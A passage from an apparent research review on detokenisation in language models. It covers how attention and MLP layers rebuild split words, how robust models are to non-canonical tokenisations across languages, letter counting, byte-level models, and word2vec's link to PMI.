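When the pairs shared the first token, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so the patch changed very little. For these pairs, patching the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs and are not shares of one total.

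The results suggest that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The evidence for the MLP's role is less clear than the evidence for attention's, because an MLP patch from "folder" into "food" also carries whatever the MLP computed from `lder` alone. Some of its 53% may therefore have little to do with joining two pieces.

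Two checks make it unlikely that any early patch would have done the same. Busigin and Pinter applied the attention patch to ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words. They also patched in vectors from unrelated words, which closed 8% of the gap in the attention test and 12% in the MLP test. The real attention patch also changed the output, raising agreement with the successful word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful split itself.

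Most of the attention effect comes from three heads in layer 1, which together close 39% of the gap. Their output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with a cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so attention doesn't produce a finished representation of the word. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at the last position to zero lowers average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Doing the same to any MLP after layer 3 makes very little difference.

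### Longer words and other models

A model needs more layers to rebuild a word that is split into more pieces. Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into up to six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as `ant` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion` and `part` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion`. They patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which it contained enough information to recover the word. Patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. A third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one.

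The middle pieces help carry information from the first piece to the last. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at the middle positions with vectors from the failed run, canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. Both runs had the same tokens at those positions, so the drop must come from losing the information from the first piece that the original vectors contained.

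The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, but at very different depths. The difference followed the way each model represents the order of tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position (first, second, third) to the token's embedding. Llama2 uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into the attention score. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers the score as the distance grows. The last three columns here give the first layer at which the patch closes 80% of the gap:

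| Model | Position method | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

GPT-J needs one layer to rebuild a two-token word, while GPT-Neo needs five. The models use the same tokeniser and training dataset, so neither can explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to relative distance can pick out the previous token sharply in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which token is the previous one. They haven't tested this explanation.

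A study of GPT-2's weights offers some support. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took apart the attention score in the first layer without running the model on any text. The vector that enters this layer is the token's embedding *e* plus the position's vector *p*. Leaving aside rescaling and a bias, the score between positions *i* and *j* therefore splits into four terms, where *W* combines the query and key matrices:

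$$s_{ij}\approx e_iWe_j^{\top}+p_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWp_j^{\top}$$

The first term depends only on which two tokens are involved. In some heads it is highest for tokens that belong together. For `tarian`, the best match in the whole vocabulary is `Liber`, and for ` Jackson` the top matches are ` Peter`, ` Jesse` and ` Michael`. The second term depends only on the positions and broadly favours nearby tokens. So GPT-2 tends to attend to the right piece from the start. That isn't enough to rebuild the word, since patching the residual stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 XL, compared with 60.5% in Llama2-7B.

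### Predicting a failure from the early layers

If Llama2-7B has mostly rebuilt a two-token word by layer 2, the vector there should already reveal whether the attempt will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the layer 2 vectors in each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}$$

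A new split's score is how far its vector extends along $\hat d$. A randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in Wikipedia sentences. When the direction is computed only from isolated words, the figure is still 91% for different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the results range from 76% to 94% for isolated words and from 86% to 99% for words in sentences.

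Busigin and Pinter propose using such a score to flag tokenisation failures before the model finishes its answer. These percentages probably overstate how well this would work, because the test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hard cases. The score also predicts low canonicity, which often but not always leads to a wrong output.

### Words that the model never puts together

Kaplan and colleagues mainly study the words that canonicity can't cover, those with no single-token version. They argue that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words much larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. In their repetition test, they copied the vector at a word's last piece into a new prompt. Llama2-7B wrote out the correct word in up to 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. The figure rises to 77.4%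 if success at any layer counts.

The model never produced the other 22.6% of words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the inner lexicon doesn't include those words. But the lexicon might include a rare word that still fails the test, because the model must also turn one vector back into several tokens in the right order.

They had more success with words that have their own token. When they split these words at random into two to five pieces, for 93.2% of them the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other in at least one layer. With typing errors, such as two swapped letters, the figure was 66%. The model can therefore often recover the intended word from a misspelling, but in about a third of cases there was no sign in this test that it had.

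Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the vector at that token's position. At most positions the probes work well in the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy drops sharply within the first few layers, both for that token and for those before it. Llama2-7B's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into ` n` + `ort` + `he` + `astern`, none of which means anything relevant. By the middle layers, the probes can recover much less about the spelling of such a word from the vector at its last piece.

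They call this drop token erasure. The name is a little strong, since layers only add to the residual stream, and the probe can miss information in a form it wasn't trained to find. But the drop is much smaller at the first and middle pieces of a name, and single-token names keep information about the preceding token almost perfectly. This fits the view that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole name at the last position.

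Feucht and colleagues tried to use this effect to list the words a model treats as units. At each position in a sequence, they measure how far the probes' probability for each of the two preceding tokens falls between layer 1 and layer 9. They add the falls for tokens within the sequence and subtract those for tokens outside it. They also add the fall for the sequence's last token, measured at its own position. They then divide the total by the number of terms, which is 2*n* + 1 for a sequence of *n* tokens, so that sequences of different lengths can be compared. A high score means that the model loses information about the tokens inside the sequence but not about the text around it.

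In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although others, such as "gold medalists", are also plausible units. So erasure appears clearly on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular word.

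### Does the MLP look the word up or compose it?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second stage as retrieval, in which the MLPs supply a stored vector for the word after attention has collected its pieces. Feucht and colleagues give a good reason to expect some kind of storage. Nobody could predict the meaning of "patrolling" from `pat` and `rolling`, so the model must have learned it separately.

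Kaplan and colleagues tested this on words such as "eating", which they split into `eat` + `ing`. They removed the MLP outputs at `ing` that decoded to "eating", which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream then fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The drop is less surprising than it looks, because they removed the vectors that pointed towards the word and then measured how closely the remainder pointed towards it.

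Their second test avoids that problem by asking for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model answered 88% correctly. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that decoded to the country's name lowered it to 41%. So the model uses these outputs to answer. But the result would be the same whether the MLP retrieved them from a store or worked them out from the pieces.

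Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the MLP's normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a discrete look-up, in which a stored entry either matches or doesn't, would have produced a sudden step, so they reject that explanation.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the experiment changed the strength of the MLP's output only after the MLP had computed it. Even if the MLP had looked up a complete stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector, then three quarters, then all of it could move the result gradually towards "poor". A better test would change the MLP's input, for example by blending the attention signals from `po` and `err` in different proportions before `or`. A sudden jump in the output from one word to the other would favour a look-up,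 while a gradual change would favour composition.

The two sides are also closer than "look up" and "compose" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and the model may store a word in more than one layer. An MLP that adds several learned vectors in proportions that depend on the word's pieces fits both descriptions.

Other work suggests that a model rebuilds a word in steps. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to parts of words as well as whole ones. The tokeniser splits the name "Layla" into `L` + `ay` + `la`. In the first layer, the vector at `ay` decodes to "Lay", and in the fifth layer the vector at `la` decodes to "Layla". They found this gradual joining in several languages, which is evidence against a single look-up of the finished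 word, although the model could still look up each part. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rebuilt vectors preserve whether a word's meaning can be worked out from its parts in every model and layer tested, but preserve the word's length in only some of the models. This suggests that detokenisation keeps meaning more reliably than form.

### Text fed in one character at a time

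The most extreme way to split a word is into single letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions from four question-answering tests, first with the canonical tokenisation and then character by character. They also checked whether the original tokens reappeared inside the model. At each layer $\ell$, they compared every vector with the input embeddings and kept the five closest tokens. If $T$ is the set of canonical tokens in the question and $P^{(\ell)}$ the set of all tokens found this way, the recovery score is the share of the original tokens that turn up:

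$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|T\cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change, with the highest recovery score of any layer in brackets.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8 → 93.3 (96.8) | 95.6 → 93.3 (53.8) | 88.6 → 52.8 (69.9) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.6 → 86.6 (96.6) | 91.6 → 87.6 (55.4) | 76.6 → 42.8 (71.2) |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7 → 74.8 (96.4) | 85.3 → 76.2 (51.1) | 73.9 → 40.5 (55.9) |
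| OpenbookQA | 87.8 → 80.0 (95.7) | 86.6 → 78.4 (51.6) | 77.0 → 46.2 (58.6) |

Gemma and Qwen lose less than ten points on every test, even though they rarely receive ordinary words letter by letter. Llama loses more than thirty points on each.

The highest recovery score doesn't explain this, because Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen on all four tests. Timing seems to matter more. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers. Llama recovers only about a quarter early on and the rest in its middle and late layers, which is probably too late to help with the answer.

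Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the recovered words. At each character of a word *t*, they subtracted the part of the vector *h* that points along the word's output vector $w_t$:

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot w_t)\,w_t$$

(This removes that part exactly if $w_t$ has length 1.) They did this from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Starting in the early layers lowered accuracy substantially in all three models, while starting late had little effect. In Llama, only a small share of words were recovered early, but removing them caused a large drop in accuracy. The many words recovered later hardly mattered to the answer. One weakness is that they detected words with input embeddings but removed them with output vectors. Qwen2.5-7B keeps these in separate tables, so the two directions for a word may differ.

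Yang and colleagues also stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another. Blocking this attention in the first five layers reduced recovery in every model and on every test. Blocking it from an early layer to the end also lowered accuracy far more than blocking it only in later layers. In one example, they blocked it only within the word "France" in a question about that country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still favoured capital cities, but it had lost most of the information about which country was meant. This is a single example, but it shows that the block can damage one word without disrupting the rest of the sentence.

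The contrast between Gemma and Llama may be due as much to size as to design. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-2-2B loses 33.7 points, almost as many as Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen models lose 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Within both families, the larger models also recover more words early. Size doesn't explain everything, though, because Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model does far better than Llama's. Mistral-7B has a recovery pattern much like that of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model but loses 58.4 points, and Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

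### Adding rebuilt words to the vocabulary

If a model can turn several pieces into one vector, a developer could store that vector and use it as a new token. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Llama2-7B. They took each word's vector from the first layer where the repetition test succeeded and converted it into an input embedding and an output vector. They then briefly trained a small adjustment to these new entries, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy with the new tokens was 51.9%, against 52.2% for the original model. Averaging the embeddings of the pieces instead gave 47.3%. Across three datasets, the new tokens shortened the input by 10.5% to 14.5%.

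The savings could be much greater in languages whose words tokenisers split into many pieces. Mehta and colleagues found that the tokeniser of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English. They tried the method in fourteen languages. For several that don't use the Latin alphabet, it beat simpler ways of creating the new embeddings by about 20 points on standard tests.

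FragMend extends the whole-word method to parts of words, such as the "Lay" in "Layla", because one part can occur in many words. It added two to three times as many entries from the same small sample of text. In Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, it shortened the input more than the whole-word method did and was no less accurate.

Almost all the evidence from patching and probes comes from English text and from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, several of them now years old. Mehta and colleagues show that detokenisation also takes place in a larger, more recent model and in languages with little training text. It appears to depend on how well the model handles the language, since accuracy fell for languages that Qwen doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. The gains were modest in two smaller models.

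## The same text split differently: how much the answers change

The string ` cat`, with its leading space, is normally a single token, but shorter tokens can also spell it. It can be split at any of the three places between its four characters. If the vocabulary contains every possible piece, there are 2³ = 8 token sequences, from ` cat` to four single characters. For a string of *n* characters, the maximum is $2^{n-1}$.

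Real vocabularies lack many of these pieces. To get the exact number, count backwards from the end of the string. If $N_i$ is the number of ways to spell everything after the first *i* characters, then $N_n=1$ and

$$N_i=\sum_{j}N_j$$

where the sum covers every position *j* for which characters *i* + 1 to *j* form a token. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use a toy vocabulary of single letters plus `re`, `ol`, `ution` and `revolution`. It can spell "revolution" in nine ways, out of a maximum of 512. For whole sentences the numbers are astronomical. With Gemma 3's tokeniser, a typical Bengali sentence has about 10⁶⁴ valid splits, as Ghosh and Jyothi report in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

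Because models train almost entirely on canonical splits, they may treat other splits of the same text differently. Pohl and colleagues found that models give most of a text's probability to the canonical split and much of the rest to splits that are almost the same, such as one with a single token divided in two. If a model can process other splits correctly, it must be generalising from something else it has learned, such as how to rebuild rare words from their pieces.

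### English questions with unusual splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this with three chat models on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. They left the text of each prompt unchanged but split its canonical tokens into smaller ones, either at random or into single characters. Finer splits generally lowered scores more. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal score with random splits and 90.8% with single characters, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

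These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing also earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that usually offer four answers, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing would get about 25% right, so it lost roughly four fifths of its advantage over guessing. The losses also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen lost only 3.6 points on ARC-Easy, but fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on the Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to.

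Much of this robustness appears only when developers train a model to follow instructions. Before that stage, Llama and OLMo produced garbled text, including words like "Yoou" and "haviin", when prompts were split into single characters. Yet Llama could repeat a re-split word correctly 90.8% of the time before instruction training, and 92.0% after. It could not reliably tell a re-split word from a real misspelling at either stage. It chose correctly 48.2% of the time before the training and 55.8% after, where guessing would give 50%.

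Zheng and colleagues therefore think that both versions recognise the word but treat it as misspelled. An untuned model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings too, whereas a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. A further experiment supports this. They tuned a small Llama model on instructions and answers, and 78.6% of the words it then produced were common English words. When they removed the markers that separate the instruction from the answer, the share was 7.0%.

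A different split can even help. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected this, and Llama-3.1-8B improved on all of them:

| Task | New split | Canonical accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Describing program code | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
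| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | digits grouped from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into `100` + `000` + `0`. The value of the first group then depends on exactly how many digits follow it. Grouping from the right gives `1` + `000` + `000`, where the groups stand for millions, thousands and units, as they do in 1,000,000.

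The gains from single characters are less consistent, because splitting text into characters helps with some letter tasks and hurts with others. The same model lost 15.3 points with single characters on CUTE, which was one of the original 20 benchmarks and also tests spelling and the handling of letters.

### Languages other than English

English is a favourable case because it takes up a large share of tokenisers' vocabularies and models train on a lot of it. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six benchmarks. When the text was split at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its average score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When it was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Llama's losses are about twice those Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, but the benchmarks differ, and Ghosh and Jyothi's random splits can also cross the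 boundaries between canonical tokens.

In Qwen and Gemma, English, French and Russian held up fairly well as the splits became finer, while Basque and Dutch lost much more. In Llama, even German, French and Portuguese dropped substantially. Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. They argue that languages with more fragmented words are more sensitive to a change of split.

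Their statistical evidence for this is mixed. They used a model's answer to the canonical version of a question, and how fragmented the text was, to predict whether the model would answer the re-split version correctly. In English, each extra token per word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.33. In Basque, one of the languages that suffered most, the factor was about 0.87, so fragmentation made little difference. These calculations compare questions within one language, so they can't explain why one language does worse than another. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of vocabulary, training data and other factors.

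Finer splits also make the input longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, they tested splits that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Here are some of the results on a multilingual version of ARC:

| Language | Canonical accuracy | Different split, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
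| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the gap largely persists when the splits are similar in length to the canonical ones. It does in Hungarian and Arabic but not in English, French or Chinese, and the average loss across the 24 languages in this test is 2.8 points. The canonical scores appear to be those of Qwen3-8B, which loses about 6.5 points with unrestricted random splits. Length may explain some of the difference between the two losses, but splits of similar length probably also move fewer boundaries, so the test can't show how much.

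A small drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model copes well with unusual splits. Qwen's tokeniser already splits Kannada, a language of southern India, almost into single characters, so a random split changes little. With random splits, accuracy fell from 47.4% to 44.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 56.7% to 44.6% in Gemma-3-12B. Gemma looks far more brittle, but it is also much better at Kannada when the text is split in the canonical way.

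### Replacing a word with itself

A model can also produce unusual splits in its own output. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue that this contributes to reasoning failures. They bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words, which gave them more than 11,000 replacements. Sometimes the output contained the original word in different tokens, which they call a phantom edit. For example, "unbelievable" went in as one token and came out as `un` + `bel` + `ievable`. They argue that the model treats the change of tokens as a change of word, and therefore treats the task as complete.

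The data don't establish this. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one token with one other token, and most of these seem to have switched between the versions of a word with and without a leading space. The brackets alone could cause that switch. When a bracket comes directly before a word, the tokeniser uses the version without a space, so a model that copies the word but drops the brackets has to use the version with a space. The model has still failed to replace the word, but the new token is correct for its new position.

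About a fifth of the phantom edits split the word into more tokens than before, and brackets explain these edits less well. But the models sampled their tokens at random, and slightly altered splits always have some probability, so a few would appear by chance.

Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits then fell to about 5% of outcomes or less, and the models replaced more words successfully. However, blocking these tokens makes it harder to write the original word, so replacements should increase regardless of what caused the earlier failures.

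Replacing words in a news article also requires little reasoning, and Ayoobi and colleagues leave arithmetic and multi-step problems to future work. Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic test is better evidence for Ayoobi and colleagues' claim, because changing only how the digits were grouped nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

### Spelling and counting letters

If "strawberry" reaches a model as `straw` + `berry`, the two token numbers don't show which letters they contain. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens, so the model could still count the r's by learning that the first token has one and the second has two. Models do learn such facts, but imperfectly. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), probes that tested whether a token contains a given letter were right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2.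 In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probes recovered a word's first letter, last letter and length better than a simple baseline in all 16 models, but beat the baseline for letter counts in only two. That baseline was already right 67.6% of the time, and in a redesigned counting task with a weaker baseline, probes beat it in 14 models.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models how many characters a word has. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. When the models reasoned in writing first, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, but random strings of the same length, which tokenisers split into smaller pieces, were often easier than real words. This suggests that accuracy depends on the tokens as well as the length. Evidence on the leading commercial models is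 mostly anecdotal. In Opper's *How many r's are there in "strawberry"?*, a web page that collects single answers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both correctly gave three and spelled the word out letter by letter, which puts each letter in a separate token. TechRadar (2026) reported that when ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that it could now answer this question, users found that it still got "cranberry" wrong.

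### Training on many splits

Developers can make a model less sensitive to how text is split by varying the splits during training. One method, StochasTok, picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times. Steger and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Language Game, a set of questions about the letters in words.

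StochasTok can't produce every split. It can't turn `revolution` into `re` + `vol` + `ution`, for instance, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token that it could use as an intermediate step. Steger and colleagues therefore developed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all splits that differ from the canonical one by a given amount. The second column below gives the number of extra splits per canonical token during fine-tuning:

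| Fine-tuning method | Extra splits | Canonical accuracy | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training on enough different splits almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, without lowering accuracy on canonical text. The trained model takes no more compute to run, since it can still use canonical splits. Training takes more compute, though, because the extra tokens lengthen the text and the StochasTok runs used ten random versions of each of 10,000 examples. The model was also trained and tested on the same kind of letter question, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

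Putting solved examples with random splits in the prompt takes less compute. With ten such examples, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on re-split Language Game questions rose from 72.3% to 80.7%. On six general benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.9.

Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English questions, using thirty copies of each, most with a different split. Average accuracy across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text. The relative loss from random splitting therefore hardly changed, although they call the fine-tuning an effective remedy. Training on thirty identical copies of each question raised accuracy on random splits to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the additional training and only about one point from the variety of splits.

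### Reading bytes instead

Developers can also give the model direct information about spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added each token's letters and their positions to the token's embedding, which improved letter counting by 14.8%. This didn't teach the model to reverse a word, and when asked for "wheat" backwards, it still wrote "wheat".

If a model reads single bytes instead of tokens, each text has exactly one possible sequence. For *Byte Language Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained byte models and ordinary token-based models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On CUTE, the byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, while the token-based models' scores rose from 69.9% at the smallest size to 80.8% at the largest.

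The main drawback of byte models is that they need more computation. A typical token covers about four bytes, so a byte model processes about four times as many positions. The byte models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token-based models trained with the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues also passed the input through the token-based models' layers four times, which removed most of the byte models' lead at equal parameter counts. That lead therefore seems to come largely from the extra computation, while the byte models' results on CUTE are easier to attribute to their access to individual letters.

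Some newer designs, including BLT, H-Net and ByteFlow, reduce this computation by grouping bytes into segments inside the model. In BLT, the first layers combine bytes into segments of varying length, the middle layers process the shorter sequence, and the last layers turn it back into bytes.

Wang and colleagues found signs that an ordinary byte model learns to do something similar. When their 1-billion-parameter model copied English words written without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. When they made seven of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes each, without retraining it, its performance stayed close to normal. The same change made the token-based model perform much worse.

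## How words that occur together become linked: yellow and the school bus

Even a model that reads every letter of "doctor" correctly can learn little about the word's meaning from its spelling, so it has to learn the meaning from the surrounding text. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth expressed the same idea in 1957, writing, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

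A word's usual neighbours are not quite the same as its meaning, though. American school buses are yellow, so texts about them often mention the colour. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". The explanation starts with how training turns a word's neighbours into numbers.

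### Measuring an association

It isn't enough to count how often two words occur together, because a common word such as "the" occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose we cut a collection of text into 1,000,000 windows of a few words each. "Doctor" occurs in 1,000 of them and "hospital" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, we would expect to find "hospital" in one in 500 of the "doctor" windows, or 2 in total. They actually share 200, which is 100 times as many, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. "Forest" occurs in 1,500 windows, so we would expect it to share 1.5 of them with "doctor" by chance. They share only one, which gives a PMI of about −0.4.

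That negative value is very weak evidence that "doctor" and "forest" tend not to occur together. With 1.5 shared windows expected, chance alone would produce one shared window or none more than half the time. If the words had shared no windows, the PMI would have been minus infinity. Researchers therefore often replace every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, also give an intuitive reason for this: people can easily think of something that goes with Canada, such as snow, but find it much harder to think of something that doesn't, such as desert.

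In a table of PMI values with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour, each word's row is its vector. "Doctor" and "surgeon" would have similar rows, with high values under "hospital" and "patient", even if they never appeared in the same window. A high value in one cell means that two words occur together, like "yellow" and "bus", while similar rows mean that one word could often replace the other, like "yellow" and "blue".

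### From a huge table to short vectors

The full table would have about 36 billion cells for the 189,533 words that Levy and Goldberg took from English Wikipedia. The program word2vec, released in 2013, does not build this table. Each word has one vector *w* for its role as a word and another, *c*, for its role as a neighbour. Its skip-gram method goes through the text and raises the dot product *w* · *c* for each real pair of neighbours. For each pair, it also draws *k* random neighbours and lowers their dot products with the word.

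Levy and Goldberg worked out where these two pressures balance. Let *A* be the number of times a pair occurs in the text, and *B* the number of times it should come up among the random draws. For the dot product *x* of that pair, training maximises

$$\ell(x)=A\ln\sigma(x)+B\ln\sigma(-x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The slope of this function is $A\,\sigma(-x)-B\,\sigma(x)$, which is zero when $e^x=A/B$. Since *B* is *k* times the count that chance predicts, the best value is

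$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\ln k$$

With five random draws per real pair and the same ratios as in the example, the dot product would settle at 3.0 for "doctor" and "hospital", and at −2.0 for "doctor" and "forest". So word2vec approximates the PMI table, shifted by a constant, as the product of two much smaller tables. Mathematicians call this factorising the table, and word2vec does it without computing a PMI.

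The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to vary independently of the others. With 1,000 numbers per word, the vectors were still 6% to 7% away from the best possible score. Frequent pairs count for more in training, so errors on rare pairs can be larger. The formula covers a word and its neighbour, but Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that words with similar neighbours must end up with similar vectors, which is the property people mostly use word2vec for.

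### What transformers do with the counts

Today's language models are mostly transformers, the design with layers of attention and MLPs, and they train by predicting the next token instead of scoring pairs. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what a simplified transformer without MLPs learns at the start of training. Its weights stay close to combinations of three tables, which record

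- which token directly follows which,
- which tokens tend to have the same predecessors, so that one could replace the other, and
- which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text.

In a collection of children's stories, these tables link "red" with "truck", "happy" with "excited" and "fish" with "pond", respectively.

Im and colleagues then examined Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary transformer whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. Early copies matched the theory closely in almost every layer. Later copies moved away from these simple associations, starting in the earlier layers, but kept much of the pattern for a long time.

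Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a similar change in three Pythia models. They replaced each attention head with its average behaviour, so that one token attended to another with a typical weight instead of one that depended on the sentence. Early in training, the models predicted real text just as well with this replacement. It began to make their predictions worse around the time they learned to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt.

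Averages still capture much of what happens inside fully trained models. Adler and colleagues used average attention to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was above 0.9 through the middle layers. Replacing average attention with a table of co-occurrence within five words made the predictions worse. A trained model's typical behaviour therefore reflects more than co-occurrence counts, and its behaviour on a particular prompt can differ from both the counts and its typical behaviour. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on speech to children first relied on surface co-occurrence and later improved in ways that co-occurrence couldn't explain.

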